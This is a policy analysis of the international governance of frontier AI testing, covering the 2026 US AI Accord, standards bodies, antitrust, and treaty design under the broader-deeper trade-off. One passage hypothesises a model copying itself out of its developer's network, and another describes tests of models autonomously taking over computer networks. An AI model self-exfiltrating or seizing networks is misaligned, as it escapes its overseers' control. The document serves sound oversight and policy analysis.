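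The external auditor's job is narrow. In the text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the company's "controls, monitoring, and detection" work as intended. An auditor could confirm that they do without measuring how much the model would help someone make a weapon. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the Accord has no common auditor and no single method of testing, so six auditors could do quite different jobs.

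The four layers also include no capability threshold, whereas the Seoul commitments had companies set their own risk thresholds. The Accord's signatories made a useful addition by promising outside audits, but they did not say what finding would make them withhold a model.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. He did create a task force to oversee it, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its vice-chairs include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. In October, *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force had adopted its charter.

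The Accord originally had no deadlines, but the task force and the six companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, agreed on some when they met on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance (quoted in CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

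The dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but only on the simplest points, such as whether it has hired an auditor. It is much harder to judge whether the auditor is any good, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that there is no date for finishing the audits. The planned Authority would set qualifications for auditors, but it may not open until after the companies have hired theirs.

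Even so, a company might hesitate to ignore the task force. The administration had held up launches by OpenAI and Anthropic earlier in the year, and it could do so again. This gives the administration some power over the signatories without a new law, but outsiders cannot predict when or why it will use that power.

### Cohere's charge of a cartel

On 13 September, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez agreed that AI needed guardrails. In a post quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he wrote that the dispute was about who would draft the rules, who could take part and whose interests the rules would serve.

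Cohere competes with these companies, so Gomez has an interest too. Hassabis's plan would also exempt any model below the frontier, which could spare smaller developers the cost of the tests. But a company exempt from the rules may have no part in writing them, and would have to accept them if its next model reached the frontier. Hassabis told Axios that being a designated frontier laboratory would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have". If customers treated that label as a mark of quality, the body he proposes would give its founders a marketing advantage.

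Cost is a more serious problem for a small company that does reach the frontier. Thirty days of review and a team of specialists cost it roughly as much as they cost Google, but it has far less revenue to pay for them. An industry fund could cover the testing, but not the sales lost during the review.

A common test would also be harder to pass for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If a model available only through its developer's own service fails, the developer can add a filter and try again. A filter does little for an open-weight model because users can remove it. The added difficulty could be fair if open-weight models are more dangerous, but the companies writing the test would also profit from keeping free competitors off the market. According to 李, Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the Authority's first round of evaluations,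 but could come under its standards later.

### Competition law

"Cartel" is also a legal charge, because American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on prices or on limits to what they produce. A shared test method is unlikely to break that law. An agreement to delay new models looks much more like a limit on production, and Hassabis's body could coordinate such a delay.

A safety motive may not be a defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price, rejecting its argument that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. A case from 1988 is even closer to Gomez's complaint. Makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring had packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association with new members, who voted down a proposal to approve plastic pipes. The margin was four votes, and the Supreme Court later ruled against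 the steel-pipe makers.

Felstead worried more that fear of lawsuits would stop useful cooperation, even when it was legal. In 2024, Anthropic had asked regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination the law allowed. Felstead suggested official guidance, or new legislation modelled on existing rules for joint research and information sharing.

SEC supervision also helps protect FINRA from antitrust claims. In 1975, the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions, because Congress had put the SEC in charge of supervising them. The three developers may lose a similar defence by going ahead without government oversight. The FTC chairman's place on the task force might reassure them, but state governments and rival companies can bring antitrust cases too.

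### Companies judging themselves

A developer that tests its own model has a large financial stake in the result. According to a New York Times report cited by Duball, OpenAI's executives had pressed for faster model testing months before the Hugging Face break-in, and the company ignored staff concerns about security. Even if a developer's experts know how to run a careful test, they still need the company's permission to take the time.

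The companies reply mainly by pointing to outside auditors. But under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor, and an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate mortgage investments, and many investments with top ratings later failed. The Authority could reduce the problem by assigning auditors to companies and paying the auditors from a common fund, but reports of its plans mention only setting auditors' qualifications.

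Another critic, Alex Pascal, who directs a Harvard research centre on the internet and society, argued that reducing AI's risks requires strong legal liability and regulation, and changing the race between developers. Zuckerberg defended the Accord as a first step, and its text leaves open the possibility of turning the commitments into law. At the time, however, Trump opposed federal legislation and Congress was deadlocked.

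### From an American standard to an international one

The leading developers want their standards to apply abroad, and they want the United States to go first. Hassabis called his plan a starting point for shared international standards. In June, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law that included a stronger CAISI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). In September, OpenAI asked the US government to lead a global effort on standards for AI systems that improve themselves, as Stan reported.

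Self-improving systems are a sensible subject for a common standard because testing them just before release would be too late. A company could use such a system internally to build a stronger one long before selling either. A standard would therefore have to cover internal use, where outsiders see least and developers' knowledge is most valuable.

But an American lead would leave other countries roughly where they are now. Britain or Kenya could adopt the finished standard but would have had little say in its content, and their trade lawyers could not easily call it international if the body that wrote it was closed to them.

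The absence of Chinese developers is the largest gap. None signed the Accord, and the Authority's three founders are all American. Hassabis would apply his rules to frontier models from any country, but an American body could at most keep a Chinese model off the American market. Even that would be difficult if anyone could download the model.

A private body could in principle admit Chinese companies without waiting for a treaty, much as Zhipu.ai joined the Seoul commitments. The American companies would then have to design tests with firms they accuse of copying their models, and persuade the US government, which is tightening its chip controls, to allow it.

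## The case for dividing the work among several forums

None of these forums could handle testing alone. The United Nations, for example, has no laboratory, and the developers have a financial stake in the results. Some analysts therefore think governments should give each part of the work to the body that does it best.

Political scientists call this arrangement a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with different members and no single body in charge. In climate policy, for example, a UN convention, the Montreal Protocol, the G20 and a coalition of large cities each deal with part of the problem, and none has authority over the others. For AI, many people have instead proposed a new institution. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, counted 49 such proposals but left open whether a new body should do the work itself or coordinate others.

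### Two designs

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) divides the work into four functions and discusses which kinds of institution suit each.

| Function | Kind of body | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing the science | A standing panel that takes no position on policy | Governments with very different rules can still accept its findings |
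| Setting standards | UN bodies for a minimum, smaller groups for stricter rules, technical bodies for the details | An agreement among all states is likely to be weak |
| Sharing the benefits | Partnerships of governments, companies and foundations | Poorer countries need money and training, and donors will want safeguards |
| Preventing and handling crises | Exchanges between rival powers and an early-warning system | A treaty with inspections is unlikely while those powers are racing |

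Under this design, the G7 could treat a UN testing standard as a minimum, write a stricter one and later invite other countries to adopt it. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, grew this way. It rates countries' rules, and banks tend to do less business with countries on its blacklist. The International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council have since accepted its standards. But the Carnegie paper warns that rival groups of states could copy the method and promote their own standards.

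*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a looser design, based largely on what governments were already doing. In this design, the G7 starts new rules, because its members are fairly like-minded and host many of the developers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, collects companies' reports on how they apply those rules. Safety institutes work out how to test models, and standards bodies write specifications that countries with different laws can all use. Part of this design already exists. The G7 agreed on a code of conduct for developers in 2023, 49 other governments joined a group that supports it, and the OECD built the reporting system.

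The two designs differ most over duplication, which the Carnegie paper treats as a drawback and Kerry and colleagues see as a strength. They compare AI governance to the internet, where data can take another route if one link fails, and they expect parallel efforts to act as natural experiments. But data can change routes only because every network uses the same protocols. Testing bodies don't have shared protocols yet, so a result from one may be of little use to another.

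### One test from the laboratory to the law

Suppose a government institute wants a common test of whether a model can take over a company's computer network without human help. Its staff build a simulation of one, decide how many attempts the model gets, and ask institutes in other countries to repeat the test. If the results agree, the institutes can recommend the method. The Network completed its first best-practice guidance in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), but no developer has to follow it.

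To give the method wider standing, a national standards body could propose it to the ISO and IEC committee. The committee would probably adopt only part of it, because anyone can buy an ISO standard and developers could train their models on any test tasks it contained. The standard could instead explain how to isolate the simulated network, count the attempts and report the results. The institutes would keep the tasks secret and replace them as models improved.

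A parliament could then require developers to test by that standard before they release a model. It would have to add whatever the committee had left out, such as the success rate at which a developer must delay the release. It would also have to decide which edition of the standard to name. If the law names a particular edition, developers know what they have to do, but the rule becomes outdated. If it names whichever edition is current, the committee's unelected delegates can change what the law requires.

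Finally, an evaluator has to run the test, which takes skilled staff and access to both the model and the secret tasks. Companies already sell related services. In October 2026, the British Standards Institution, Britain's national member of ISO, began testing chatbots and similar products for correct answers and toxic language, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. Testing whether a model can break into a network requires different skills and much tighter security.

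The formal standard would probably take longest. ISO usually needs about three years from proposal to publication, so a method that a country proposed in 2027 might become a standard in 2030. On the three-month cycle that Hassabis suggested, the tests would have changed about twelve times by then. A formal standard therefore suits the parts of a test that change slowly, such as definitions and report formats, much better than it suits the tasks.

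### How ISO and IEC write a standard

Each member country has one vote in the ISO and IEC committee, cast by its national standards body. Some of these bodies are government agencies and others are private. The American member, the American National Standards Institute, is private and also runs the committee's secretariat. The experts who write the drafts often work for companies that will have to follow the standard.

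A project starts with a proposal, which the participating members must approve. Experts write a working draft, and the committee revises it until no important group firmly objects. The national bodies then vote on a full draft. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A final vote may follow before publication. The committee can also issue a technical specification, a less formal document that does not need the wider vote.

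ISO used that shorter route for its general guide to testing AI. The final draft of *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) came out in May 2025, and ISO (2025) published the specification that November. The specification, which costs 159 Swiss francs, explains how to apply an older series of software-testing standards to AI systems by identifying the risks and then choosing suitable tests. A further part, on checking that a system meets its requirements, was a final draft in 2026, according to ISO's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

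The project closest to frontier testing is ISO/IEC 42119-8, which would cover benchmarks and red teaming for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). MLCommons, an industry group that builds benchmarks, is contributing to the project. Singapore put it forward for discussion in April 2026 at a meeting of more than 35 national bodies, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reports that American and Chinese delegates both attended. This makes the committee one of the few places where the two countries work on the same text about testing.

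By late 2026, the committee had published general guidance on testing AI but no standard specifically for general-purpose models. Even 42119-8, which is about how to build and run good tests, would not settle which abilities are too dangerous.

### The European committees

Europe's own standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have had a joint AI committee since 2021. Its members are also national bodies, but their votes carry different weights. The European Commission starts the process by requesting standards for particular legal requirements. Commission staff attend the committee's meetings but do not write the drafts, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The drafts then go to a public enquiry and a vote.

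The Commission then checks the finished standard against the law and can list it in the EU's Official Journal. Once it is listed, authorities must presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, unless they can show otherwise. The standard stays voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it must prove in another way that it complies with the law.

The Commission first asked for AI standards in 2023. By April 2025 the work was behind schedule (Kroet, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*, 2025). That October, CEN and CENELEC asked for a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They wanted the standards ready by the end of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025).

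CEN-CENELEC published the first of these standards, EN 18286, in July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. In *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), CEN-CENELEC said that the standard "changes everything". The standard sets rules for a company's quality management, meaning its procedures for controlling and documenting its work, and includes no test of what a model can do.

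In July the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use in hiring, partly because the standards were late, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Most of these rules were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026). This is probably the best evidence against dividing the work, because elected legislators had passed a law and then had to wait for committees they did not control.

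The standards that Europe is waiting for would not cover frontier testing. The European Commission's request for standards covers ten topics, including accuracy and cybersecurity, all for high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, the Commission relies on a voluntary code of practice to help developers meet their legal duties.

Outsiders also find the process hard to follow. The drafts are confidential, according to ETUC's trade union newsletter, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). In November 2026, after a complaint about transparency and the range of experts on the committee, the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the process more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

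### Forum shopping, duplicated work and gaps

When there are several forums, a state or company can take a matter to whichever suits it best, which is known as forum shopping. Microsoft did this with office documents. In 2006, ISO and IEC approved a format backed by Microsoft's competitors. Microsoft took its own format to Ecma, an industry standards body, which approved it within about a year and sent it to ISO and IEC on a fast track. Only 53% of participating members supported it in the first vote, in 2007, but it passed in 2008 after revisions, leaving two international standards for much the same job.

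Governments also choose the forums that suit them. Kerry and colleagues note that China prefers to work on AI inside the UN system, where states decide, while the United States prefers arrangements that include companies. In 2024, a UN advisory body proposed a new UN office to coordinate AI standards. Member states instead used their Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy, to ask existing standards bodies to collaborate. If testing rules become costly, each government will have a reason to favour the forum whose rules cost its own developers least.

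Duplicated work is also common. The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI had overlapping members and expert networks until they combined their efforts in 2024. The Commission asked for a European standard for managing AI within a company even though ISO and IEC already had one, because the existing standard's aims and definitions did not match EU law. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that China began building its own safety benchmark for AI models in July 2026. Running tests in parallel can reveal mistakes in each, as Kerry and colleagues hope, but only if someone compares them.

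Gaps are harder to notice than duplication. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect what happens when prevention fails. A company's policy may cover what it will do if its own model crosses a threshold, but not what a cloud provider, a power company or a foreign government should do, and none of them knows how the others would react. For example, if a model copied itself out of a company's network but could not make itself more capable, it is unclear who would have to act, or how urgently.

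Mengesha proposes a registry to fill this gap. A public authority would keep a set of scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each state in advance what would make them act and what they would then do. The authority would check the plans for gaps and overlaps. Mengesha acknowledges that organisations might file impressive plans they were unable or unwilling to carry out. Regular exercises would expose some of these plans.

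However, the paper argues for starting with small arrangements rather than a single world body. Mengesha thinks global agreement is unrealistic for now and wants countries and companies to use compatible procedures so that they can join these arrangements up later.

### What the division of labour would need

Someone has to carry the work from one body to the next. Singapore, for example, belongs to the Network and also proposed 42119-8. Other members of the Network could send their testers to the ISO and IEC committee, but they would have to pay for this, and the testers would have less time to test models.

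The bodies also need common definitions. If a country's law counts "one attempt" differently from the standard, evaluators may have to run the test twice. Such terms are much easier to agree on before anyone has written them into law, as the two quality-management standards show.

Thresholds are a bigger problem, because no institution clearly has the job of setting them. Each country that adopts the standard will have to choose its own unless the 27 nations that promised shared thresholds at Seoul, or some other group, agree on them.

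A law also needs a plan for when one of the bodies is late. The AI Act lets the Commission write its own specifications if the standards bodies fail to deliver, but the EU postponed the duties instead. A government that wanted tests to start on time could name an institute's published method as a temporary rule and replace it once the formal standard was ready. The temporary rule would have received less international scrutiny, but developers could not avoid testing by delaying the committee's work.

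## Does wider membership produce weaker standards?

Supporters of small groups of states believe that each reluctant member weakens the text. Political scientists call this the broader-deeper trade-off, where a broad agreement has many members and a deep one makes its members do much more than they otherwise would. The New Delhi Declaration seems to be an example, with 92 endorsers and no required tests.

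### Five states and one rule

Suppose five states are negotiating how many days independent evaluators must have to test a frontier model before its release. All five must accept the same number, and each has a limit above which it would leave the negotiations.

| State | Most days it would accept | Frontier models its developers release each year |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 0 |
| C | 45 | 1 |
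| D | 30 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 8 |

If all five join, the rule cannot be stricter than five days, because E would refuse six. Without E, the other four could agree on 30 days. If D also stayed out, A, B and C could agree on 45, and A and B alone could agree on 60. Each time the most reluctant state leaves, the remaining states can agree on a stricter rule.

But a rule that requires more days of testing also covers fewer models. The five-day rule covers ten models a year, the 30-day rule two, the 45-day rule one and the 60-day rule none. Whether the four willing states should leave E out depends on whether it is better to test ten models briefly or two thoroughly. If five days is too short to find a dangerous ability, the five-day rule is worth very little.

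Majority voting would not help much. Three of the five states would vote in favor of 45 days, but E could then stay out, since no state has to sign a treaty it dislikes.

### The advice to start small

The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made the best-known case against broad agreements in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They argued that states keep most of their treaties because most treaties ask for little that the members were not going to do anyway. They were responding to colleagues who had concluded from this high compliance that punishment was rarely necessary. Deeper agreements, they argued, give members more reason to cheat and so need more enforcement. On this view, it means little that nobody has broken the New Delhi Declaration, because it would be hard to break.

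Two years later, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom turned to membership. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains their model with the example of pollution in a shared body of water. Eleven states vote on a single limit. If the states are ranked from the one that wants the least pollution to the one that wants the most, the sixth is in the middle and its preference wins. If only the first five form the group, the third state's preference wins, and the limit is much stricter. They therefore recommended that committed states start alone and admit others once those states were willing to accept strict limits. Amodei's coalition of democracies would grow in a similar way.

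### Letting duties differ

Gilligan traced the trade-off to the model's assumption that every member must adopt the same policy. Many treaties do not require this. Under the Montreal Protocol, the United States, Japan and Canada could each emit a different amount of ozone-depleting chemicals.

The five states negotiating over evaluators could do the same. C could promise 45 days, D 30 and E five. E's weak promise would not lower the other two. All ten models would get some testing, for a total of 115 days a year, compared with 50 under the common five-day rule and 60 under the four-state rule.

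Gilligan's own example goes further, because the willing states do more once the reluctant one joins. Each of five states suffers a loss equal to the square of the gap between its own pollution and the level it prefers, plus the squares of the other four states' pollution levels. Four states prefer to emit 1 unit and the fifth prefers 2. One of the four proposes a treaty that sets a separate limit for each member.

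| | Proposer | Each of the other three willing states | Reluctant state | Total pollution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Treaty without the reluctant state | 0.465 | 0.333 | 2 | 3.465 |
| Treaty with all five | 0.514 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.182 |

Including the reluctant state lowers total pollution by more than a third. That state's cut is worth so much to the others that the proposer can ask them for deeper cuts and still get their consent. The proposer keeps part of the gain and pollutes slightly more than it would under the smaller treaty.

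The result depends on some generous assumptions, including that no treaty takes effect until every invited state accepts. Without that rule, the reluctant state in the model would be better off outside the treaty, where it could enjoy the others' cuts without making any. Gilligan acknowledged this limitation. A real testing agreement would probably take effect without the United States, so it could refuse to join and still benefit from safer foreign models.

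The model also leaves out competition. If E's companies can release an AI model after five days, C's company may lose customers by waiting 45 days, so C may refuse to go much beyond E's level. But excluding E wouldn't solve C's problem, because E's companies would then not have to wait at all.

Gilligan accepted that a trade-off between wide membership and strong standards can still arise when an agreement's main purpose is to set one common policy, such as a shared currency. Test methods are partly like that because countries need to compare results, but the duty to act on a result can vary much more easily. A testing agreement could therefore set one method for everyone and different duties for countries with and without frontier developers.

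### Evidence from other agreements

The evidence from trade agreements is mixed. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the WTO, began in 1947 with 23 members. Gilligan found no sign that its founders kept any country out for being too protectionist. They admitted India, one of the most protectionist states in the world, as soon as it became independent. But *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* finds that the GATT and the WTO increased trade between their members most when they had the fewest members.

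The stage of the negotiations may matter too. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that large groups of states have trouble agreeing on deep terms in their first trade agreement because their members want different things. They expect the problem to disappear in later agreements that build on the first. In environmental policy, *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* shows with a mathematical model that a coalition can start small and grow large, which fits the advice of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom.

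"Depth" also covers several features of an agreement that may affect membership differently. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, compared more than 200 global environmental treaties. Fewer states joined treaties with very specific obligations, but monitoring and enforcement did not seem to deter them. If AI is similar, a precise capability threshold would deter more states than inspections would. But environmental treaties are weak evidence for this, since an inspector of frontier models might see commercial and military secrets.

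### Comparing the AI texts

The international texts on frontier AI show which elements of a testing standard governments and companies have been willing to sign. In the table below, "promised" means that the signatories committed to doing something themselves. "Urged" means only that they asked others to do it, called it important or agreed to explore it.

| Text | Membership | Required testing | Independent evaluation | Thresholds | Verification | Consequences |
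|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Urged | No | No | No | No |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | 27 countries, including the US but not China | Urged | Urged | Promised to develop them | No | No |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first, including American and Chinese ones | Promised | Urged | Promised, at levels each company chooses | No | Promised: no development or deployment if the risk stays intolerable |
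| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the US | No | No | No | No | No |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 92 endorsers, including the US and China | Voluntary measures urged | No | No | No | No |
| Carolina Principles, September 2026 | G20, including the US and China | No | No | No | No | No |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission, without the US or China | Urged | Urged | Urged, without levels | Urged | Urged: a meeting of states |
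| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies on the Dutch list, without the US or Chinese government | Common framework promised | Promised "where appropriate" | No | No | No |

The table appears to support the idea that wider membership produces weaker standards. The four texts with the most countries or the largest powers have almost nothing in the last five columns, while texts from smaller groups fill more of them. Scientists complained about this early on. Before the Seoul summit, Philip Torr, an engineering professor at Oxford, said it was time to go "from vague proposals to concrete commitments", according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024).

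The comparison is crude, however, because the texts come from different years and have different purposes. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) described a general move in 2025 from safety towards innovation and competition. That year the G7, with only seven member countries, issued a leaders' statement on AI that was mostly about prosperity and getting businesses and governments to use AI. A small group won't write a strict testing rule if its members have other priorities.

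Comparing texts from the same summit is fairer. At Bletchley, the narrow arrangements went further than the broad declaration. Britain had partnerships on AI safety testing with the United States and Singapore, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. At Seoul, the wider group went further. The promise of shared risk thresholds came from the 27 countries behind the ministerial statement, not the smaller group behind the leaders' declaration. Ministers agreed on the more specific text despite the extra countries, but they postponed the hard part, which was choosing the threshold levels.

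### When signing costs little

The Call for Control mentions all five elements, but only as requests. Most of its first signatories have no leading frontier developer. A rule that delays models from California would place little burden on Iceland or Kenya, though it might delay their access to those models. By the standard of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, the same provision on mandatory testing would be deep for the United States and shallow for Iceland.

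This makes it hard to tell whether the Call is fairly strict because the group was small or because complying would not burden its members. In the example of five states, A and B could write a 60-day rule that would not affect any model.

Governments that backed both a weak text and a strong one within weeks provide a better test. Australia, Canada, Germany and Türkiye belong to the G20, whose members all reportedly backed the Carolina Principles on 2 September. On 21 September, the leaders of those four countries asked companies for mandatory tests. The cost of testing to those countries can hardly have changed in 19 days, so the change in membership probably explains part of the difference between the texts. But innovation ministers dealt with the first text and heads of government with the second, and the first was not meant to address the dangers of frontier models.

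The companies at Seoul are an exception. They would have to pay for the tests and for any delay, yet they accepted the fullest set of promises in the table, partly because each would choose its own threshold, as in Gilligan's treaty with different limits. Even then, some were slow to follow through. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 companies that had joined had published a safety policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Allowing different duties can attract the companies that matter most, but some may choose duties that don't require them to change what they do.

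### The Carolina Principles

The G20 is a useful test of the trade-off because it is much smaller than the United Nations but includes both the United States and China. Its members, 19 countries plus the European Union and the African Union, account for 85% of the world economy, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026).

G20 ministers agreed on *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) at a meeting that the Trump administration hosted in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Each list of principles starts with "We aim to", and none mentions AI by name. The ministers would rely on existing regulators where appropriate and limit new rules to problems that current law cannot handle. They would also consider what people lose when a technology arrives late. They want testing mainly to find out whether a product works, often under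 relaxed rules so that it can reach the market sooner.

Business Standard reported that the principles call on governments to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI. The published text is a little milder, since it states a preference for existing regulators but does not rule out new ones.

In a longer statement from the same meeting, the G20 ministers said that consumers "will determine which AI models best meet their needs" through competition. Customers can judge whether a model writes good software, but not whether it would help a stranger make a biological weapon, and the people harmed might never have used the model. Competition is therefore a poor substitute for the tests that governments have been discussing since the Bletchley summit.

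The two texts leave some room for a testing standard. The ministers want to advance "measurement science for AI" and to promote standards that specify a result and let companies choose how to reach it. A rule that evaluators must be able to stop a model within a minute, by any method, would be one such standard. The ministers also call on members to develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty. This allows members to have different duties, as Gilligan recommended, but it sets no minimum, so a member could have no duties at all.

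The United States, the government least interested in new rules, drafted the Carolina Principles and wanted them to be light, so the 20 governments did not weaken a strict draft. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it took an "enormous amount of work" to get every country to agree, and the support of both China and Russia made the result unusual. At least one member that accepted the guidelines wanted more coordination on risks. Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission welcomed innovation but said after the meeting that governments also had to prepare together for attacks by rogue models.

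An earlier G20 text shows that the absence of the most reluctant member may not be enough to produce stronger standards either. In November 2025, the other members adopted a declaration in Johannesburg that the United States declined to join. According to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*, the declaration treated AI mainly as a tool for development and called for help for poorer countries. Without the United States, the group changed the emphasis of its AI policy but did not produce a rule for testing frontier models.

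### The Manchester Compact

G20 leaders were due to consider formally adopting the Carolina Principles at President Trump's golf club near Miami in December 2026. Britain then takes over the G20 presidency. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027.

Burnham has been developing the idea since September, when he said that Britain's ties with the EU, the United States and China could make it an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November, he told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a tipping point and might soon improve itself with little or no human help. He cited a letter in which AISI warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits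 Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails for the Compact:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
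- AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The guardrail on independent experts goes well beyond the Carolina Principles, and the one on incidents resembles a demand in the Call for Control. None of the four guardrails mentions a threshold or specifies what should happen to a model that fails a test. They are also so general that governments could accept all four and still disagree about what access an expert should have.

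AISI is supposed to supply some of the detail. It promised to publish proposed international standards for discussion before the Miami summit. They had still not appeared at the start of December, when International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reported that they were expected. AISI's 12 October post, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, may indicate what they will contain. It sets out the technical practices that AISI thought developers needed most urgently.

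Starting with AISI's drafts has an advantage. In Gilligan's model, the state that proposes a treaty gets better terms than the states that accept it, and the Carolina Principles suggest that the same may be true of the G20. By presenting a technical draft a year early, Britain could get other governments to argue about its details instead of whether to have a standard.

Burnham's model is the G20's response to the financial crisis, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which summarises an analysis by Politico. At the 2009 London summit, hosted by Gordon Brown, leaders pledged $1.1 trillion to support the world economy. Every member was suffering from that crisis and stood to gain from a recovery, whereas a testing rule would mainly burden two members, and one of them, the United States, does not want it. In September, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail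 AI needs is a "strong and smart" president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

When The Economist asked Burnham whether Britain could get the United States and China to agree on supervising AI, he said "that feels challenging" (Hornung 2026, *Burnham*). He also said that British sanctions would keep Vladimir Putin out of the country. However, Russia is a G20 member, and the group's joint declarations normally need every member's consent.

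Britain has not yet settled on the kind of agreement it wants. The Enikos headline uses the phrase "coalition of the willing", which suggests going ahead without the most reluctant members. But diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas* reported that Burnham, like his foreign secretary, wants one set of global principles and standards. If "one set" means the same duties for all, the G20 would face the same problem as the five states with one rule.

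A more promising compact would set common test methods and report formats but give members different duties. The United States and China would have to test frontier models before release and publish their own thresholds. Members without frontier models would have to share incident reports and help trace attacks across borders. Washington might agree to publish a threshold it chose itself, and other governments could then press it to explain a very lax one. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until November 2027 to act, so members might start using the common methods before they agree on anything else.

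### What side payments could change

Governments can also offer a reluctant state a side payment, which is a benefit given in return for a concession such as accepting a stricter rule. If the other states persuaded E to accept 15 days instead of five, evaluators would gain 80 days of testing across its eight models. That is slightly more than the 75 days that C and D provide between them, so a modest concession from a state with many models can justify a side payment.

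Offering assistance can bring more states into a treaty. China and India joined the Montreal Protocol only after its members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help poorer countries replace the banned chemicals. In the comparison by Bernauer and colleagues, more states joined environmental treaties that offered assistance.

The benefit has to suit the state receiving it. Thompson and Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* points out that a treaty with the same terms for everyone wastes incentives on states that would have complied for less. Separate deals can match each state's costs, but each one has to be negotiated. For AI, this suggests a common text with a few side deals for the members whose consent matters most.

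Access to the best models is an obvious thing to offer countries without frontier developers in return for their support. But the United States controls most of that access and could use it to get a weaker standard. A government that badly wants an American model might drop its demand for mandatory tests. Britain could hardly match such an offer, since its own AISI needs the US government's permission for early access.

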